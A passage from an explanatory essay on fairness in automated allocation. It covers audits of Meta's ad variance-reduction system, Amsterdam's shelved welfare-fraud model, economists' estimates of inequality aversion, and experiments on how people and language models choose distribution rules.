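Meta also met the slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions. But Guidehouse calculated these results from totals that Meta supplied, so its review is better evidence for Meta's arithmetic than for the accuracy of the underlying data.

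### Thirty-six pairs of advertisements

Imana and colleagues tested VRS as ordinary advertisers. They ran each ad twice, once with VRS and once without, for 24 hours and with a budget of $20 each time. They turned VRS on by labelling the ad as housing. Meta requires real housing ads to carry that label, so they couldn't have run one without VRS. Instead, they used ads for other things, such as golf, a hair product and university courses. They tested six ads, each on three audiences for race and three for sex, for a total of 36 pairs.

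The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and had equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Meta doesn't report viewers' race, so for the race tests the researchers chose Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, then inferred race from location.

Without VRS, the racial disparity was above 10 per cent in all 18 race tests. With VRS, it was below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. The disparity between men and women was smaller to begin with, at below 5 per cent in 15 of 18 tests without VRS.

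The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads with VRS. This method compares those ads with their own average, which could make VRS look more accurate than it is. But the estimates (42 per cent Black and 45 per cent male) are very close to the make-up of the voters Meta could match to accounts (43 and 45 per cent), so the reduction in racial disparity is probably real.

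VRS also reduced the number of people who saw the ads by 9.82 per cent on average, and raised the cost per person reached by 12.02 per cent. The second figure mostly follows from the first, because reaching a tenth fewer people with the same budget raises the cost per person by about 11 per cent. Reach probably fell because VRS shifts ads away from some people who are cheap to reach and towards others who cost more. Advertisers pay the extra cost, and Meta doesn't report how much it is.

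The researchers looked more closely at the six pairs for the hair product, which they expected to reach mostly Black women without VRS. In four pairs, fewer people in both groups saw the ad when VRS was on. These were all three comparisons of men and women, and one of the three comparisons of Black and white users. In a fifth pair, one group's audience shrank substantially and the other's did not grow by as much.

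This is levelling down in a deployed system, though six $20 campaigns for a hair product are weak evidence about housing. The two copies of each ad also ran on separate audiences, and competition from other advertisers may have differed between them. The average fall in reach is better supported because it comes from all 36 pairs.

Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, but it seems to have had much less effect on them. When the researchers labelled the hair ad as housing, about 43 to 44 per cent of its audience was Black. When they labelled it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55 to 60 per cent, not far below the 60 to 65 per cent without VRS. The disparity under the job and credit labels stayed above 10 per cent, a limit that the settlement imposed only for housing.

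### Meeting the target without helping anyone

The target is based on impressions, and one person can account for many of them. Imana and colleagues give the example of a housing ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, the disparity is zero, even though the ad reached 100 men and only one woman. The researchers recommend counting the people reached instead.

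The target also counts every ad equally, however many impressions it has. Meta is allowed to exceed the 10 per cent limit on race for 19 per cent of ads, and could in principle choose the largest ones. To estimate the effect, the researchers examined about 33,000 political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19 per cent of these ads had 78.9 per cent of the impressions.

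This calculation shows what the target would allow if housing ads vary in size as political ads do. It isn't evidence that Meta exempted large advertisers. The Justice Department said in January 2023 that VRS would operate on all housing ads, and Guidehouse's results were slightly better for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300. But a campaign with 1,000 impressions is small, so this comparison doesn't show what the results were for the largest campaigns. Imana and colleagues suggest setting separate targets for small and large campaigns.

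They also tried a simpler way to reach a balanced audience, splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns aimed at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the combined results with one $20 campaign using VRS. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more Black users, white users, women and men at a lower cost per person, so balancing the audience didn't require the loss of reach seen under VRS.

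Splitting the budget also removes the incentive to level down, because showing the ad to fewer women doesn't help a campaign aimed at men. But an equal budget doesn't guarantee equal impressions if one group is more expensive to reach. Housing advertisers also can't target people by race, so Meta would have to split the budget for them using its own estimates of race. If it tried to balance many overlapping characteristics, the separate budgets would become very small.

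### After court oversight

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, four years after the court approved the settlement. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have said publicly whether Meta kept, changed or switched off VRS after that.

The ad categories that activated VRS still existed a month later. On 29 July, Farah and Jain's *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* (2026) announced changes to automated targeting for housing, employment and financial campaigns, but didn't mention VRS. Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), a log for developers that runs to 5 November, doesn't mention it either. These omissions are weak evidence of whether Meta kept or dropped VRS, since it could do either without changing anything that developers use.

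Outsiders would need new data to find out. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest from October 2024 and revised that December. Repeating the paired ads would also take some extra work, because Imana and colleagues inferred viewers' race from the market areas in Meta's advertising reports, and Meta replaced those areas with another company's on 22 June 2026.

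### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to remove a disparity from Smart Check, its system for selecting welfare applicants to investigate, before putting it into use. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and have a higher share of those investigations end in rejection. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, so an unnecessary investigation can harm the applicant.

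Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the model calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. None of the 15 stated an applicant's sex or ethnic background, but some could still be correlated with them. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee then checked each flagged application, a second investigated it if necessary, and a third made the final decision.

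The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7 per cent of those with it. In a trial on applications from 2021 and 2022, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

Another measure reversed the comparison between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Among the people the model flagged, 39.6 per cent of the Dutch and 33.3 per cent of the non-Dutch had done nothing that called for investigation. Both results are possible because, as the figures imply, about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones were labelled as worth investigating. Those labels depended on city staff's judgement and may have been biased. The city chose its measure to spread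 the burden of needless investigations evenly.

To correct the bias, the city gave some past cases more weight in training and others less. Suppose the records cover 50 Western and 50 non-Western applicants, and staff labelled 20 of the Western and 30 of the non-Western applicants as worth investigating. Weighting the 20 by 1.25 and the 30 by 0.83 makes each group count as 25. The remaining 30 Western applicants are weighted by 0.83 and the remaining 20 non-Western applicants by 1.25, so these groups also count as 25 each. Nationality no longer predicts the label in the reweighted data.

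After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants in the trial data. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Among people who didn't need investigating, the model had already flagged full-time parents more often than others, and that difference grew after reweighting. The city had measured results for parents, so this disadvantaged group wasn't hidden.

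### The pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on all new applications for about three months (June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, April to July according to the Algorithm Register). The bias mostly reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men.

The model also failed at its main task. Investigations increased but were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. In late November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the project.

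Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but the reason the bias changed direction is less clear. The city ran the journalists' tests on its own computers, gave the journalists only totals, and couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

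A reversed bias doesn't show that non-Dutch applicants gained. If the model wrongly flags more people in every group, non-Dutch applicants can be wrongly flagged less often than Dutch ones and still face more needless investigations than before.

The city's reweighting changed how much each past case counted in training, which still minimised the average loss. No term in the objective measured the gap in wrongful flags, so the pilot doesn't show how an inequality penalty would have performed. But a penalty calculated from the same records could have failed in the same way, because it would have equalised errors among past applicants, and the people who applied in 2023 may have been different.

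VRS avoids some of this difficulty by measuring the disparity and adjusting the bids while an ad is running. Amsterdam couldn't easily have done the same. Meta knows immediately who has seen an ad, but the city finds out that it has wrongly flagged someone only after checking their application, and it may never find out about the people it should have investigated and didn't.

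## How strong the penalty should be and who sets it

Somebody has to pick a number for whichever objective designers choose, whether it is λ for a penalty, ε for a curve, or the level of a floor. In the example of the 100 people, the objective selects P when ε is 0.3 and Q when ε is 0.5. Few people have a view about whether 0.3 or 0.5 is right, so economists translate the number into a question that people can answer.

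### The leaky bucket

In 1975 the economist Arthur Okun asked readers to imagine one family earning $45,000 and four families earning $5,000 each. A tax takes $4,000 from the rich family for the poor ones, but the government carries the money in a leaky bucket. Some is spent on administration, and some is lost because people work less. Okun would have accepted the transfer until 60 per cent of the money leaked away. Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan (2017), in *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency*, calculate that this implies an ε of about 0.43 for income.

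For small transfers between two people, a given ε makes the transfer worthwhile as long as the share that leaks is below

1 − (poorer person's level / richer person's level)^ε

The table gives this limit for someone with twice another person's utility, and for members of A and B under P and Q.

| ε | Twice as much | Under P (10 and 1) | Under Q (9 and 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 68% | 12% |
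| 1 | 50% | 90% | 22% |
| 2 | 75% | 99% | 40% |
| 3 | 88% | 99.9% | 53% |

So a designer who sets ε to 2 accepts that, starting from P, it's worth taking almost 100 units from members of A to give one unit to members of B.

Moving from P to Q is a leaky transfer, because A gives up 90 units and B gains only 60. The two policies tie when ε is 0.39. At that value, the designer would accept a leak of 59 per cent on the first units transferred but only 9 per cent on the last, because by then B has nearly as much as A.

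The same question makes λ easier to interpret. With a Gini penalty at λ = 1, a unit for a member of B counts about 2.1 times as much as a unit for a member of A, so the designer accepts leaks of up to 53 per cent. Unlike the limits in the table, this limit stays the same whether B's members are nine units or half a unit behind.

### What surveys and tax systems imply

In *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy*, Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek collected 435 estimates of ε from 24 studies. Some estimates come from people's answers to leaky-bucket questions. Others are the values of ε that would justify a country's taxes. Estimates based on whole tax systems or income distributions are mostly between 1 and 2. Those based on transfers from one identified person or country to another are usually below 1. The review found little support for values above 3.

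Foreign aid shows why a large leak needn't mean a large ε. In one case in the review, 89 per cent of British aid for education in Zambia leaked away. The implied ε is only 0.54, because people in Britain consumed roughly 60 times as much as people in Zambia. Even that figure assumes donors knew about the leak and accepted it.

*Leaky Bucket in the Real World* (Pirttilä and Uusitalo, 2007) found that answers also depend heavily on how the question is put. According to Gaspar and colleagues, the survey asked 3,000 Finnish adults about a transfer from people earning over €3,300 a month to people earning under €800. Even when only half the money would leak, fewer than 30 per cent were in favour, so the median ε was below 0.5. But when the same people chose between whole income distributions, most picked the most equal one, which put the median at 3 or above. A separate study of taxes and benefits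 put ε for Finland at about 1. When one person has twice as much as another, an ε of 0.5 would allow a leak of 29 per cent, an ε of 1 would allow 50 per cent, and an ε of 3 would allow 88 per cent.

Allocating loans with an AI system could resemble either kind of question. The system's designers choose between whole distributions, but each decision may take a loan from one identifiable applicant and give it to another. So it isn't obvious which range of estimates the designers should use.

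Del Campo and colleagues call it a "heroic assumption" that existing policies show what people think is right, since taxes also reflect who has political power. Some economists start instead from principles, such as the principle that taking a percentage of a richer person's income and raising a poorer person's by the same percentage is always an improvement, provided the richer person stays ahead. This requires an ε of about 2 or more. Applied to utility under P, it could mean taking one unit from a member of A to give a member of B a tenth of a unit. Anyone who thinks this is too large a loss for A's member has a reason to choose a lower ε.

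The family of curves may describe people's views poorly. Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999), in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, asked students in Australia and Israel leaky-bucket questions and found that a welfare function based on the Gini measure generally fitted the answers better.

### From income to utility

Nearly all these estimates concern income, so designers can't apply them directly to utility. Suppose Ann earns four times as much as Ben, and a survey respondent thinks an extra dollar matters four times as much when it goes to Ben. The respondent's ε for income is 1. But if utility rises with the logarithm of income, Ben gets four times as much utility from the dollar as Ann would, so the respondent is a utilitarian, with an ε of 0 for utility.

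If utility rises with the square root of income instead, Ben gets only twice as much utility from the dollar as Ann would. The respondent must then be giving Ben's utility double weight because he has half as much utility as Ann, which is an ε of 1 for utility. The same answer therefore fits both the first view and the third, depending on how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises.

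Economists also disagree about how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for British officials on comparing costs and benefits in different years, assumes that utility is logarithmic but cites estimates in which the value of money falls faster. If those estimates are right, a respondent with an ε of 1 for income gives the poor less weight than a utilitarian would.

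The survey estimates of ε are more useful when a system's score is in money, as with wages or loans. If the score is meant to measure utility, it may already include much of what ε captures, and applying the full ε would count that part twice.

### Weights in government

Governments have faced the same choice when deciding whether a regulation is worth its cost. In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget published guidance, called Circular A-4, that allowed agencies to weight costs and benefits by income. The weight for a group was

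(group's median income / national median income)^−ε

At an ε of 1, a dollar for a group with half the national median income would count as two dollars. Here ε measured how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. A utilitarian could use these weights, because they converted dollars into utility and gave no extra priority to people with less utility.

The guidance applied to proposed rules from March 2024. The first weighted analysis in the Federal Register appeared that year, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), whose author worked on the guidance. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in early 2025, when the weights had been in use for less than a year, and brought back the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes.

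Britain has moved the other way. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes the stronger encouragement to use distributional weights in the Treasury's updated guidance. But in that guidance, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), HM Treasury also tells officials that a single measure of social value isn't enough to judge a proposal, and that decision makers have to balance it against other considerations, including who gains and who loses. An AI system can't make that judgement during training, so its designers have to set the balance beforehand.

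### Choosing without knowing one's place

People other than experts and officials could also choose how strong the penalty should be. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested Rawls's idea that people choose fairly when they don't know their own position. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four players harvesting trees in separate fields, some dense and some sparse, and chose a rule for an AI assistant. One rule had the assistant collect as many trees as possible by helping players with dense fields, and the other had it help the players who started out worst off. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and the others chose after.

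In four of the five studies, people who didn't know their field were significantly more likely to choose the rule that helps the worst off, with odds ratios from 2.2 to 9.3. A ratio of 2.6, the figure in the second study, would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing that rule to 72 per cent. A chart in *How can we build human values into AI?* (2023), a summary by Gabriel and McKee, shows that almost 75 per cent of people who didn't know their field chose it.

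The exception was the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the rules with "Principle A" and "Principle B", so participants had to rely on bar charts. The difference between the two conditions was not significant in that study, so the effect may depend on words like "most disadvantaged".

The researchers also gave people new positions and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off now stood to gain by switching. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen without knowing their field kept the rule, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known it. Most people who had chosen to maximise the harvest switched when they would benefit, whether or not they had known their field.

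These results count somewhat against Harsanyi's prediction that people in this position would maximise the total. The largest harvesting bonus in the first study was £1.50, too little for diminishing marginal utility to explain why participants didn't. But stakes this small also meant that participants gave up little money by being fair. And in the fourth study, participants knew that the other three players were bots but still favoured the worst off more often when they didn't know their own field, which concern for the other players can't easily explain.

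The experiments don't supply a value of ε either, because participants could choose between only two rules. Choosing Q over P shows only that a person's ε is above 0.39. With more options, people may not choose either extreme. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), which studies norms among AI agents, describes an earlier experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer in which 34 groups of five students had to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income. Weidinger and colleagues report that this line of research found support for combining a floor with maximisation, which is closer to the fourth view than to maximin.

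In *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), an interview with the magazine Nautilus, Weidinger and Gabriel say that choosing principles for AI requires democratically legitimate methods, not only such experiments.

### Training on votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system to win votes instead of choosing a formula themselves. In their game, one player gets 10 coins a round and three others get between 2 and 10 each. Everyone decides how much to put into a shared fund, which grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides the fund among them. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how real people played and voted, then trained the system to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people then played under the learned rule and a rival rule, and voted between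 the two.

| Rival rule | What each player receives | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | An equal share of the fund | 66.2% of 776 |
| Libertarian | Their own contribution plus 60 per cent | 60.8% of 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | A share based on the fraction of their coins they put in | 54.5% of 1,744 |

The learned rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins. When the three poorer players had only 2 coins each, the learned rule got 47.4 per cent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not reliably different from an even split. It won 62.4 per cent of the votes against human referees whom the researchers had trained for about an hour.

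But voters can neglect a minority. In the example of the 100 people, P would beat Q by 90 votes to 10. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority", but consider it less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players are the majority.

The rich player was in the minority but had a different protection, the ability to stop contributing. When the researchers trained a rule on simulated players who cared only about their own returns, it paid out mainly to the three poorer players. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, and everyone did worse, including the poorer players. In a vote between this rule and the original learned rule, 57.2 per cent of people preferred the original. Members of group B can't protect themselves this way, because nothing in the example makes A's utility depend on their cooperation.

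Koster and colleagues suggest changing the training objective to protect minorities, much as laws do. That might work, but someone would still have to decide how strong the protection should be, and voting was supposed to replace that decision.

### Leaving it to the model

If developers don't specify how to share things out, a language model may have to decide. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to distribute tasks among 12 smaller language models of differing ability, treating each task as a benefit to its recipient. They scored each of the 20 models by multiplying fairness (one minus the Gini coefficient of tasks per recipient) by efficiency (the number of correct answers relative to their cost). The table compares the highest- and lowest-scoring models with three simple rules.

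| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| The most efficient recipients so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (highest-scoring model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Random choice outscored 15 of the 20 models. Shi and colleagues' conclusion that most of the models are strongly utilitarian seems too generous. All 20 shared the tasks less equally than random choice did, yet none had an efficiency above 70, while the simple rule of favouring the most efficient recipients reached 122. A competent utilitarian would have been much more efficient at that level of inequality. One reason for the poor results is that several leading chatbots relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on their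 actual performance.

The recipients were also programs, so the models might treat people differently, and all 20 models date from 2025 or earlier.

Small changes to the instructions altered how the models shared out the tasks. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to a single sentence of explanation lowered its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45. Promising rewards for equal distributions, or threatening penalties for unequal ones, raised fairness by 0.08 on average across ten models and lowered efficiency by six or seven points. So if a developer leaves distribution to the model's judgement, whoever writes the prompt makes part of the decision.
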